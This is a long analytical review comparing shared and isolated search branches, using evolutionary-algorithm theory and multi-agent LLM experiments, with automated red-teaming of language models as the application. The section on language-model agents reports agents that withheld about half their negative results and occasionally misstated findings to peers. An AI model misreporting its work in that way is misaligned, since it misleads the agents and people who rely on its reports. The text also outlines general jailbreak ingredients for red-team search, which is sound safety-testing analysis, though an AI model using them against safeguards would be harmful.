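The optimum of the problem, called LOLZ, is a string of all ones. The string is divided into b blocks, scored from left to right, and the next block starts to count only when the current one is all ones. The current block scores its number of leading ones or leading zeros, but zeros add at most z points. For example, with blocks of eight bits and z = 3, a string with two complete blocks followed by a block that begins with five zeros scores 8 + 8 + 3 = 19. Further zeros add nothing, and to switch to ones the search would have to flip all three scoring zeros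 at once. When z is large, this practically never happens.

At the start of each block, zeros and ones look equally good, so a single search has about an even chance of taking the wrong direction. To succeed, it has to choose correctly at all b blocks. With 20 blocks, the chance of that is about one in a million, and 1,000 isolated searches have a combined chance of only about 0.1%. One large mixed population is also likely to fail, because its members soon all share the same choice at each block, and eventually that choice is wrong. Lässig and Sudholt proved that, with high probability, both set-ups fail even after n^(z/3) generations, where n is the length of the string.

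With overwhelming probability, islands that migrate every n^(5/3) generations find the solution in on the order of n² generations. About half of them get stuck at each block. By the next migration the others have higher scores, and their copies replace the stuck ones. Identical copies would all fill the next block the same way, but blocks that do not yet affect the score keep changing at random between migrations. By the time an island reaches one of these blocks, how it fills the block is nearly independent of how its neighbours do. If migration comes too early, islands that are filling a block with zeros and will get stuck still score as well as the rest, so their copies can replace the others.

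That last mechanism has no obvious counterpart in red-teaming with language models. Random mutation gradually erases a copied string's similarity to its source in the blocks that do not count yet. But an agent that has read about a successful attack keeps the message in its context, however long it then works alone.

Sudholt's survey also covers a more natural problem, on which frequent migration does damage and isolation works as well as rare migration. The graph consists of two loops that touch at one point, and the task is to find a route that uses each of its m edges exactly once. When a partial route first reaches that point, the search either continues into the other loop or, with probability 1/3, closes the loop it is in. If it continues, it finishes in about m³ steps. If it closes the loop, it first has to shift the ends of the route back to the junction by trial and error, which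 takes about m⁴ steps.

If λ islands evolve separately for at least m³ generations, the expected time is of order m³ + m⁴/3^λ, because the probability that they all go wrong is only 1/3^λ. On a graph with 729 edges, six islands are enough to cancel the extra factor of m. But if migration is so frequent that the first island to reach the junction can spread its choice to all the others before any of them makes progress, the expected time is at least of order m⁴/log λ. Adding islands then barely helps, because they all in effect depend on the first island's choice.

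*Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima* (Frahnow and Kötzing, 2018) compares topologies on a problem called FORK. A string of n bits scores its number of ones, except for two special strings with r zeros each. One is the optimum. The other is a trap that scores one point less, and half of all searches reach it first. Escaping it requires flipping 2r particular bits at once. In a complete graph, one island can spread the trap to all the others. In a ring, the trap spreads slowly enough for other islands to find the optimum, which then replaces the trap wherever the two meet. For every island to reach the optimum, the ring needs on the order of n^r evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the complete graph needs at least n^(1.5r). For n = 100 and r = 2, that is 10⁴ versus 10⁶, ignoring constants.

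The goal matters as much as the topology. Frahnow and Kötzing measure the time until all islands have the optimum, because a search that lost half its islands at each of many successive forks would soon have none left. Isolated islands do very badly by that standard, since those in the trap have to escape by themselves. If only one island has to find the optimum, a number of isolated islands that grows only with log n does about as well as the ring. This second standard fits red teaming better, since a red team has no reason to want the same attack on every branch.

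### What the constructed problems prove

The constructed problem LOLZ is a counterexample to the claims that isolation is always safer and that full mixing is always faster. The proofs also show that sharing does harm when the search faces a choice it cannot easily reverse, the wrong option looks as good as the right one for a while, and results spread faster than independent attempts can finish.

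These results don't show how often real problems have such traps. According to Frahnow and Kötzing, many earlier analyses found the complete graph, or another topology that spreads results quickly, to be the most efficient. On a problem without traps, every improvement is a step toward the optimum, so sharing it at once works best. People who knew the structure of LOLZ also tuned the sharing interval to it, and no red team knows its target that well.

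The guarantees also apply only to very large problems. Lässig and Sudholt's theorem requires the number of blocks to be at most n^(1/6)/16, where n is the length of the string in bits. Even one block requires a string of nearly 17 million bits, and 20 blocks require about 10¹⁵. The same effect may well appear in much smaller problems, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

### Finding both of two solutions

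TwoMax, a problem in Sudholt's survey, is closer to a red team's task because the goal is to find two different solutions. The score of a string of n bits is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. The all-ones and all-zeros strings tie for the best score and differ in every bit.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with one population that is small compared with the string length n almost never finds both solutions. Its expected time to do so is at least of order nⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁴⁴ for a string of only 30 bits. Copies of whichever solution turns up first crowd out the candidates that were on their way to the other, even though the other is just as good. If a judge scores every confirmed failure as 1, two failure families are also equally good, and a search that copies successes can lose one of them in the same way.

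Even when a search bans exact duplicates, its population fills with strings that differ from the first solution by a single bit. Similarly, if a red team removes only identical prompts, its collection could fill with reworded versions of one attack.

Keeping the lines of descent apart, so that each new candidate competes only with its own parent, does work. With μ such lines, the final population contains both solutions with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), or 99.8% for ten lines. Fitness sharing also works. It lets candidates compete but divides the score among similar ones ("sharing" here does not mean passing on results). A population of three or more then finds both solutions in an expected time of order μn log n, where μ is the population size. With a population of two, the method fails more than half the time. A search whose parts interact can therefore still find both solutions, provided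 the score makes repetition less valuable.

The separate lines' success depends on the two solutions being equally easy to reach. If 99% of searches ended at one of them, the chance that any of ten separate lines found the other would be only about 10%. Some failure families in a real target are probably much easier to find than others. Isolating the branches would then preserve their variety but not add to it, and the scoring might matter more.

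### Sharing what has failed

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that tell one another which ideas tests have ruled out, whereas the searches discussed so far share their successes. It describes a candidate answer as a set of small assertions, such as "switch 3 is on". In each round, an agent tests some of its candidates, drops those that a test refutes, and extends each survivor by one more assertion in b different ways. It also sends its test results to d other agents, which can use them to drop candidates of their own; d is called the communication degree.

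Whether this helps depends on how much one failed test rules out, and Zheng and colleagues distinguish four types of search on that basis.

| Type of search | Example | What a refuted idea rules out | Effect of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing an unknown password | Only itself | Avoids repeated tests |
| Chain | Following pointers, each revealed by the last | Only the current step | Cannot shorten the chain |
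| Hierarchical | Narrowing a fault down to one component | Everything below it on the same branch of the tree | Helps, but less as the search goes deeper |
| Factorizable | Finding a hidden combination of settings | Every candidate that contains it | Helps more as the search goes deeper |

In hierarchical and factorizable search, wrong candidates multiply as agents extend them, and test results remove them. Let A_t be the number of wrong candidates held by all N agents in round t, m the number of tests per agent per round, and q_t the chance that one reported result eliminates a given wrong candidate. Then, approximately,

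A_(t+1) ≈ b(1 − m·q_t)^d × (A_t − mN).

The critical communication degree, d_c, is the value of d at which growth and removal balance over the whole search. Wrong candidates multiply below d_c and die out well above it, leaving only the correct one. This end point is the absorbing state in the paper's title, meaning a state that a process cannot leave.

For factorizable search, a candidate in round t contains t assertions out of a pool of L, so q_t is about t/L. If the search lasts T rounds, this leads to

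d_c ≈ 2L ln b / (mT).

The paper's toy task has a pool of 16 assertions, four of which make up the hidden answer. With b = 2 and m = 1, the formula gives 2 × 16 × 0.693 / 4, or about 5.5. Zheng and colleagues predict 6.10 for this task, while the formula without its last approximation gives 5.1, so the theory's prediction is only precise to roughly "five or six".

Working through the rounds shows where the number comes from. Without communication, wrong candidates double three times and end up eight times as numerous. If each agent hears from six others, they grow by a factor of 1.36 in the first step, then shrink to 0.90 and 0.58 of their number in the next two, as each candidate contains more assertions that a report can refute. Over the whole search they fall by about 30%. With reports from five others they would still increase by about 5%. (These figures leave out the wrong candidates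 that agents eliminate through their own tests.)

### Results with language-model agents

Agents that followed fixed rules behaved much as predicted. Zheng and colleagues tested them on versions of the toy task, on a module of aircraft collision-avoidance software in which a hidden combination of inputs causes a fault, and on equations of motion with unknown terms. Agreement between predicted and measured critical degrees was 0.93, 0.97 and 0.94 respectively, where 1 is perfect. On the equations, the measured values averaged 17% higher than predicted.

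They then gave the tasks to groups of 40 language-model agents under different communication rules. In one condition, the software passed on every test result automatically. In another, the agents chose what to report and to which neighbours, and the prompt allowed them to withhold or misstate results. The table gives the critical degree on the toy task under both conditions and, for all three tasks, how often agents in the second condition disclosed their findings.

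| Model | Critical degree, automatic reports | Critical degree, free reports | Positive results disclosed | Negative results disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.55 | 12.82 | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.64 | 16.01 | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.39 | 7.87 | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.88 | 7.06 | 84% | 84% |

With automatic reports, all four models came close to the predicted 6.10. These estimates are less exact than they look, because Zheng and colleagues tested only five degrees (0, 8, 16, 24 and 39). Every value between 0 and 8 was interpolated linearly from the results at those two degrees.

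The effect of letting agents choose what to report is clearer, at least for the Qwen models. They withheld about half or more of their negative results, and each agent then needed to hear from at least twice as many others to keep wrong candidates in check. Across models and tasks, this number, the critical degree, rose more when agents reported less (a correlation of −0.91). False reports were rare, at about 1% or less. Three of the four models also disclosed negative results less often than positive ones. If a red team's branches did the same, their shared record would contain many successes to copy but little about which ideas to abandon.

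Higher reasoning effort in GPT-6 Luna worsened results on this measure or left them about the same. Zheng and colleagues found that agents converged on the most informative tests. As effort increased, the average number of different assertions they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the collision-avoidance task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the equations, even though each agent was at least as likely as before to finish the task.

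Communication may not be the only cause of this herding. Copies of one model can also converge without exchanging messages, and the paper's measure does not separate the two causes. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led agents to try a wider range of candidates. How much this lowered the critical degree varied with the model and the task.

### Which type of search red-teaming resembles

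Red-teaming has elements of all four. A hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave is a needle, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about what to guess next. An intrusion in which each stolen password gives access to the next machine is a chain. Tracing an office agent's failure to its mail tool, and then to a missing check on recipients, is hierarchical.

An attack often combines a role, a language, a topic and a way of building up to the request, so the search for new attacks looks factorizable at first. If a failed attack showed that one of these ingredients was useless, every branch could drop all attacks containing it, and the theory would strongly favour sharing failures.

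But failed attacks rarely show that much. In the collision-avoidance task, a test without a fault rules out every combination of settings it contained, because the model assumes that extra settings never remove a fault. Prompts don't fit that assumption, since adding a sentence can easily stop an attack that worked without it. A role-play that fails in English might also succeed in another language, or on the next try. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row, so reporting five failures as proof that the attack doesn't work would probably mislead the other branches.

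Zheng and colleagues describe a related danger that arises even when reports are correct. If an agent has few candidates, incoming evidence can rule out all of them while much of the space is still unexplored, leaving the agent nothing to test. In a red team, a hasty negative report could lead every branch that accepted it to stop searching an entire family of failures.

Red-teaming across families is therefore probably closer to a set of needle searches, some much easier than others. Within a family, attacks share ingredients and fail for similar reasons, so the search is more factorizable. Shared failures would then be useful mainly to branches already working on the same weakness. Branches looking for different weaknesses would gain little more than a list of what others have tried.

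All four types also assume that there is one correct answer and that the search ends when an agent finds it. A red team keeps searching after its first finding, and its branches then have to decide whether to try variations of that finding or leave it alone. Zheng and colleagues' model has no term for this decision, which affects breadth more than any other.

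## Experiments with separate populations in program search by language models

Several current systems use island models to search for computer programs, with a language model writing each new candidate. These systems resemble automated red-teaming more closely than the algorithms that theorists study do, because a language model can read an earlier success and respond to it in different ways. However, most experiments on these systems record only the best result, and only one experiment discussed here varies the exchange between islands while keeping the islands the same.

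### A language model as the mutation step

Classical evolutionary algorithms mutate candidates at random. In program search, a language model makes the changes. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes the usual cycle: select a parent program from an archive, ask the model for a modified version, run that version to score it, and add it to the archive. The prompt often includes other successful programs as inspiration. Many automated red teams follow a similar cycle.

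Google DeepMind's FunSearch established the method of evolving programs in separate populations, called islands, and found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and combined islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each of many categories. Its developers tried it on more than fifty unsolved problems in mathematics, and it beat the previous record on about one in five, according to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). These results come from whole systems, so they don't show how much the islands contributed. Later systems with islands include OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and CodeEvolve.

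In program search, a program arriving from another population usually joins an archive without replacing an existing program. Later prompts may include it, so it can influence new programs. But a prompt has limited room, and a high-scoring arrival may crowd out other examples.

### Migration, optional reading and common databases

*AdaEvolve* migrates each island's best programs around a one-way ring at a fixed interval. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the receiving agent more choice. It has three islands, each with one agent that works in a single long conversation. From time to time, the agent sees a one-line description of each of the best programs from the two neighbouring islands, and it can read the code or ignore it.

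*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes TopoFE, a system in which islands exchange ideas only when they stop producing new ones. TopoFE writes programs that add features to a data table. A feature is a new column, such as the ratio of two existing columns or a seven-day average, meant to help another model make predictions from the table. Each of the five islands works on one family of features: arithmetic combinations, statistical summaries, changes over time, encodings of categories and ranks, or nonlinear transformations.

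An island receives outside material when its best score has improved by no more than 0.01 per generation, averaged over five generations. The language model then reads a program from another island and borrows one idea from it, which it has to rewrite in the style of the receiving island's own family. TopoFE also learns which islands make useful donors. After a transfer from island j to island i, it updates a weight,

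w(j→i) ← 0.7 × w(j→i) + 0.3 × Δ,

where Δ is the gain in score from the transfer. The next time island i stalls, it borrows from the island with the highest weight.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues use a common database instead of islands. Their agents record ideas and candidate programs in it and decide for themselves what to look up. An agent can ask for the best program overall or for the best program for each idea. Agents made the second kind of request in three of eight sessions that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined. A common database therefore doesn't have to direct every agent to the current best program.

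### Dividing the search

Li and Ramakrishnan tested the parts of TopoFE by removing or changing them one at a time and comparing the results on 29 datasets, with five runs each. Merging the islands into a single pool worsened the results most. They attribute this to the search collapsing toward whichever kind of feature succeeded early.

Islands without assigned families also did worse than islands that had families but exchanged nothing. The other parts of the system were supposed to stay the same, so the islands without families presumably still exchanged programs. If so, giving the islands different work helped more than letting them exchange results. Li and Ramakrishnan plot the losses without giving their values, so the size of the difference is unclear.

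TopoFE's task is closer to red-teaming than most program search tasks are. TopoFE returns up to five features that have to be useful together, so a near-copy of a good feature adds almost nothing. A search that finds only one kind of feature should therefore score badly, though a search that narrow could still score well on a task that needs only one program.

Li and Ramakrishnan also measured breadth directly. One of their measures, the effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a set of features covers. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of an entropy. On classification tasks, the effective rank divided by the number of features averaged 0.832 for TopoFE and 0.699 for LLM-FE, the closest rival. For five features, that would be about 4.2 and 3.5 independent directions.

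But this comparison is between whole systems, and Li and Ramakrishnan don't report breadth for the versions without islands or exchange. TopoFE also rejects any feature whose correlation with one already selected exceeds 0.9. The islands may have produced the extra breadth, but this filter could have too.

The best number of islands seems to depend on the task. The system in *AdaEvolve* normally adds an island when progress stops on all existing ones. The paper compares this with fixed numbers of islands on packing circles into a square and on writing a filter for a noisy signal. Scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

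| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Islands added when progress stops | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No suggestions of new strategies | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Runs with two islands did better than runs with five on circle packing and worse on signal processing. The difference on signal processing is small compared with the variation between runs, since the five-island runs had a standard deviation of 0.081.

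The advantage of adding islands during the search is also doubtful on the signal task. The table gives 0.718 as the full system's average, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.698 as the average and 0.718 as the best of three runs with GPT-5. The paper also describes one run that reached 0.7177 without adding any islands.

The bottom row gives the scores without the step in which a separate model suggests a new kind of solution when the search stalls. Removing this step lowered both scores more than fixing the number of islands did, though only slightly more on signal processing. Islands may keep different approaches apart, but they still need a source of new ones. The experiment did not vary migration and measured only the best score, so it doesn't show whether the islands explored different solutions.

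### A large comparison of search methods

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 methods for choosing which earlier programs to build on. They used 12 combinations of four language models and three mathematical problems, and gave every method the same number of attempts within each combination. The baseline was the simplest method, which always modified the best program found so far. They ran it 30 or 100 times per combination and each of the other methods five times.

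They then built up to OpenEvolve's full method in steps, adding islands and migration together last. To compare a method with the baseline, they took its best score from five runs and checked how often it beat the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs. The full OpenEvolve method won on at least seven of the 12 combinations in 3.3% of the draws, the lowest figure of any method. A method that usually modified the best program, but chose from all earlier programs 20% of the time, did so in 91.4%. Even that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested.

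The baseline always works on the current highest-scoring program, which makes it about as narrow as a search can be, yet no other method reliably beat it. This is evidence against assuming that islands improve the best score. The study did not measure breadth, so it provides little evidence about that. The full method also contained several other changes, so the results do not separate the effect of islands from that of migration, or show that either caused the poor result.

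The runs were also fairly short, at 160 to 1,600 attempts, and dividing so few attempts among islands leaves each with little time to develop its own approach. Migration may also be rare in a short run. OpenEvolve migrates every 50 generations by default. Peng and colleagues shortened the interval to ten when they compared OpenEvolve with their own system, because the islands advanced only about 60 generations and would otherwise have migrated at most once.

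In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues studied searches that never see one another's programs. They used runs they had already collected to simulate different ways to allocate a budget equal to five full runs. Repeating one randomly chosen method five times gave an average score of 82.49%, while running five different methods once each gave 84.54%. Most of this gain probably came from avoiding the risk of choosing a poor method, because five runs of the simple baseline did almost as well, at 84.35%.

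The best result, 85.75%, came from starting 12 runs and keeping the best five a quarter of the way through, the best two at halfway, and the best one at three-quarters. These runs shared no programs, but whether each one continued depended on how the others did. A red team that cut branches in the same way could lose breadth even if its branches never shared findings, because branches working on kinds of failure that are easy to find would tend to lead early.

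### The effects of exchange

TopoFE provides the only test here that changes migration while keeping the islands the same. The full system did better than the version with no exchange and all the versions with less selective exchange. Exchanging at fixed intervals was worse than waiting until an island stalled, and choosing the donor island at random was worse still. Copying programs directly was also less effective than asking the language model to combine ideas from two islands. Li and Ramakrishnan don't report whether exchange at fixed intervals did better than no exchange, so their results support well-timed exchange of ideas more than exchange in general.

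The learned weights are weaker evidence for choosing donors carefully. The weights varied more between pairs of islands on the forest-fires dataset than on any other dataset, so the choice of donor should have mattered most there. Yet TopoFE's prediction error on that dataset was only slightly lower than the best rival's, at 0.161 compared with 0.165.

In 30 runs by Peng and colleagues, five for each combination of three models and two tasks, the system offered agents 909 programs from other islands, and the agents read 242 of them (27%). Agents submitted 215 programs after reading one from another island. Of these, 169 beat the best score on the agent's own island, but only 29 beat the best score of the whole run.

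In the other 140 cases, the island was only catching up with results the run as a whole had already matched or beaten. Thirty-six of the 215 submissions were exact copies of a program the agent had read. Catching up would add little for a red team, because another branch already has the finding. It might still help if the copied program became the starting point for something new, as when one agent adopted a neighbour's method for packing items into bins and extended it.

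Peng and colleagues point out that these counts don't show what would have happened without migration. Their main experiment removed a tool that agents used to test programs before submitting them, but kept three islands and the same migration rules throughout. It measured the quality of the final program, not how much the islands' programs differed.

A later example shows why similar results are poor evidence of copying. The task was to recover an equation for population growth that contained an unknown frequency. In the run with the testing tool, each island searched for the frequency on its own, and all three had the right equation within two submissions. In the run without the tool, one island needed more than fifty submissions to find the frequency by trial and error, and the other two built on its work. The islands reached the same kind of solution in both runs, but sharing clearly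 explains the agreement only in the second.

Having several agents share one database can save time without saving money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one agent with four on a problem of scheduling database transactions, running each setup five times. The four agents reached good solutions sooner because they could test up to four times as many programs in the same time. When spending on the model was equal, the best scores did not clearly differ.

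The experiment didn't include a comparison with four agents on separate databases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The common database might have had no effect, or it might have prevented repeated work but also drawn agents toward the same ideas, with the two effects cancelling out. Counting the different approaches the agents tried would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment tracked only the best score.

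Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of passing on advice. They copied five runs at three points each, making 15 pairs. Both copies in a pair started from the same programs and records. In one copy, another model read the earlier agents' reasoning and wrote guidance for the next agent. The guided agent beat the previous best score within two submissions in 73% of the pairs, and the unguided agent did so in 33%. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to advise Claude Haiku 4.5. The test shows that branches can pass on advice about how to search, in addition to successful programs to copy.

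### Stalling and fresh starts

Agents can get stuck even when they share nothing. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent, four separate agents and a team of four on a programming-contest problem. Team members could see one another's programs and scores before each proposal, so a good idea could spread within a few proposals. In all three set-ups, the agents made smaller changes as their conversations grew. The single agent's typical edit fell from around 100 lines to a few, while the team's fell from about 150 lines to 30. The team's reasoning per proposal also fell, from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

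An agent's own history is therefore another possible cause of narrowing, besides sharing, using one model, and rewarding only success. The evidence is indirect because Tan and colleagues measured the size of edits, not the number of different approaches, and an edit's size doesn't reliably show whether the main idea changed. But if a red team's branches become repetitive late in a run, they might have done so without sharing.

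As a remedy, Tan and colleagues erase the agents' conversations and all earlier programs except the best one, then restart from that program. To test this, they let each agent in searches that had stalled on the contest problem make 30 more proposals, either with its history or after a reset. The gains below are averages over three runs, and the final scores are calculated from the starting scores and the gains.

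| Set-up | Best score at the start | Gain with history kept | Gain after reset | Approximate score after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 920,000 |
| Four separate agents | 984,380 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1,053,000 |
| Team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% | 9.2% | 1,040,000 |

Resetting helped in every set-up and cost roughly half to three-fifths as much as continuing, because the agents no longer had to process long conversations. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that resetting works best with a team is less certain, because the team started from a lower score than the four separate agents and finished slightly below them. The team's gain also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 6.9 percentage points).

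On all four tasks in the main experiment, a team that reset three times did better than one agent or four separate agents, again over three runs each. But the team differed from the separate agents in both sharing and resetting, so these results don't show how much sharing contributed. Comparing them before the first reset gives a better idea of sharing's effect. At equal spending, the team was then 13% ahead of the separate agents on one algorithm problem and slightly behind them on the contest problem.

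The team's reset frees the agents from their old attempts but starts them all from the same program, which in an island model is equivalent to one candidate taking over every island at once. This can work well for programs because, as Tan and colleagues observe, the best one often contains the useful ideas of earlier versions. A red team's best attack doesn't contain the other failure families in the same way, so a red team using this kind of reset would do better to clear each branch's history and give the branches different starting points.

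Farahbakhsh and colleagues start new agents with an empty conversation but keep the common database of what other agents have tried. They found that, after more than five submissions without progress, an improvement was more likely to follow if a new agent took over. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the agents usually decided when to stop and may have done so when a fresh start was especially likely to help.

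## Experiments comparing agents that share with agents that work alone

Several 2026 experiments with games, programming tasks and machine-learning research came close to a clean test of sharing, in which only the agents' access to one another's results changes. Most found that sharing improved the best result once agents had enough time to build on one another's work. Few also measured how varied the agents' work was. Two studies tracked variety over whole research projects, but they changed the agents' starting directions, not their access to a common forum.

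### Teams of k and the best of k

Park and colleagues compare two quantities. The first, team@k, is the result of k agents that can read one another's findings, and best@k is the best result among k agents that share nothing. Both involve k agents, so a difference between them should show what communication adds to the benefit of extra attempts. On tasks that an agent either solves or fails, best@k follows from a pool of single runs. If s out of n single agents succeeded, then

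best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where the fraction is the chance that k agents drawn at random from the pool all failed.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small grid games with six to ten levels each. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Park and colleagues ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size on every game, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The solve rates below are averages over the 25 games.

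| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of k separate agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Team of k | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The figure of 33 rests on very few successes. Teams of five solved only four of the games. They solved the game FT09 in every trial and LP85 in 65% of trials, and these two games account for more than four-fifths of the teams' average. None of the 64 single agents solved LP85, so separate agents can catch up only on the other three games. On each of two of those games, only one of the 64 succeeded. If one more had succeeded on each, the formula would give about 21 agents instead of 33.

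Two set-ups with the same average can also solve different games. By the formula, 33 separate agents would solve FT09 about 99% of the time, each of the two rarely solved games about 52% of the time, and LP85 never. The teams of five solved the two rarely solved games in only 20% and 15% of trials. If failures in a target behaved like these games, a red team would find more by letting some branches share findings and keeping others separate than by using either set-up alone.

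At low budgets, separate agents did better than teams, and they stayed ahead until each agent had written roughly 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues also tested teams of five with only as many moves in total as one agent normally gets. None of these teams got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of another game, SB26, and they did worse than a single agent with the same total. With full budgets, teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents. But matching the solve rate of a team of three with a larger pool of separate agents would have taken 3.8 times the team's tokens, and matching a team of five would have taken 4.9 times.

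### Why shared progress adds up on some tasks

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements in a fixed order, and a score confirms each one. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i would need for stage j. The completion times are

T_best = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ and T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

An agent working alone has to finish every stage itself, while a team that shares findings moves on as soon as any member finishes the current stage. If one agent takes an hour on average to finish each of ten stages, with exponentially distributed times, a team of five would finish all ten in two hours on average, and the fastest of five agents working alone would take about six and a half.

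This assumes that the agents search independently after each transfer. If the five agents search so similarly that they perform like two independent ones, the team's average time rises to five hours. So even on a task that suits sharing, the team loses most of the benefit if sharing makes the agents search in similar ways.

In one case, agents converged quickly and still did well. Park and colleagues gave a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents 96 hours to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The agents began with four different approaches. When one produced a good recurrent network, the other three adopted its design within ten minutes, then worked on different parts of it. Later, one agent rescued its lagging version by combining it with a teammate's smaller scoring layer. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the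 best program from four agents working alone and 2,461 for the best human solution. The researchers ran only one such team.

Sharing also let one agent succeed with an idea that another could not get to work. The task was to pack irregular pieces into a rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A teammate read the message, wrote its own version without looking at the code, and made the search fast enough to be useful. The best of 20 teams of three reached a score of 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents reached 0.883.

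Some red-teaming tasks are of this kind, such as an intrusion in which each step makes the next one possible. But a search for separate failure families is closer to m = 1, where the two formulas give the same time. If finding one family doesn't make the next easier to find, sharing it doesn't speed up the next discovery. Sharing can still save work if it stops other branches from finding the same family again.

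The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, fit this account. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and two separate agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent solved it. The official test runs only after the agents have finished, so they often cannot tell which partial solution is worth building on. The scoring also favours the separate agents, because they submit two attempts and the team submits one. The team and the separate agents differ by only one or two tasks, which is better evidence that sharing has no clear advantage than that it does harm.

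### Sharing combined with instructions to differ

The team agents received more than a shared log. Their prompt told each agent to start with its own approach, to "Search widely without herding", to switch to a structurally different approach after three attempts without progress, and never to stop while time remained. Park and colleagues describe these instructions only as part of the team prompt, so the separate agents apparently did not receive them. In the games, team members who got ahead also had to wait for the others to catch up.

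Any of these rules could have contributed to the gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, though it does show that the whole set-up works well on some tasks. Park and colleagues also report no measure of how varied the agents' attempts were, so their results don't show whether the instructions kept the teams diverse.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) separates the effect of sharing from that of assigned roles more clearly. It compares four separate agents, four that share their experience, and four that share and have specialised roles. The agents had to write fast code for graphics processors, and seven combinations of task and model produced usable results. Sharing with roles gave the fastest code in all seven, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those of the separate agents. Sharing without roles sometimes gave slower code than the separate agents produced. In one case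 the running time was about 0.59 milliseconds with sharing alone, 0.52 with separate agents and 0.39 with sharing and roles. The experiment had no agents with roles but without sharing, so the roles may account for most of the improvement.

Sharing can help even when agents have no assigned roles. Wang and colleagues gave teams of ten agents a forum but no assigned work, and compared each team with the best of ten separate agents running for the same time. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, teams averaged 79.0 and the separate agents 69.1, and eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. Teams in which a manager assigned the work and relayed the findings did worse than separate agents on three tasks, whatever the budget. The workers had to wait for the manager, which suggests that delay caused at least part of the difference.

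Shared notes also don't reliably prevent repeated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and attempts while rewriting a software library in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them duplicated each other's work on two features. The first time, neither attempt had yet appeared in the record. The second time, one agent had posted a claim to the feature, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. Branches of a red team could duplicate attacks in the same way if their log contains only finished attempts.

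### Entropy collapse among nine researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine AI agents, with and without different starting directions, on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The agents, all Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate sandboxes but posted findings on a common forum and exchanged code.

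Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares two teams of agents. Every agent in one team started from the same prompt, while each agent in the other also received its own direction. The researchers deliberately left these directions vague, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. The team with different directions improved faster and scored 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. The other team reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.69.

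To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. They then calculated the entropy of the families the agents were working on at each point in the run. With nine agents, entropy can be at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents concentrated on a few families, including self-training. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. Giving the agents different directions prevented it in the other team.

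Both teams had the forum, so the experiment cannot show that sharing caused the collapse among the agents without directions. It does show that agents can share findings for days and still pursue different approaches.

The model itself may be one cause. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas before any research began. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few kinds of idea, again including self-training, although no agent had posted a result that could have attracted the others. The researchers describe this finding as preliminary.

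The main comparison used only one team of nine agents in each condition. The uncertainty bands on the entropy curves come from resampling individual agents, but agents that read the same forum are not independent. A new pair of teams could therefore differ from this pair by more than the bands indicate.

### Removing the forum

A follow-up study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), did include a team without a forum. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods to make small language models behave better. Each team worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined across several benchmarks.

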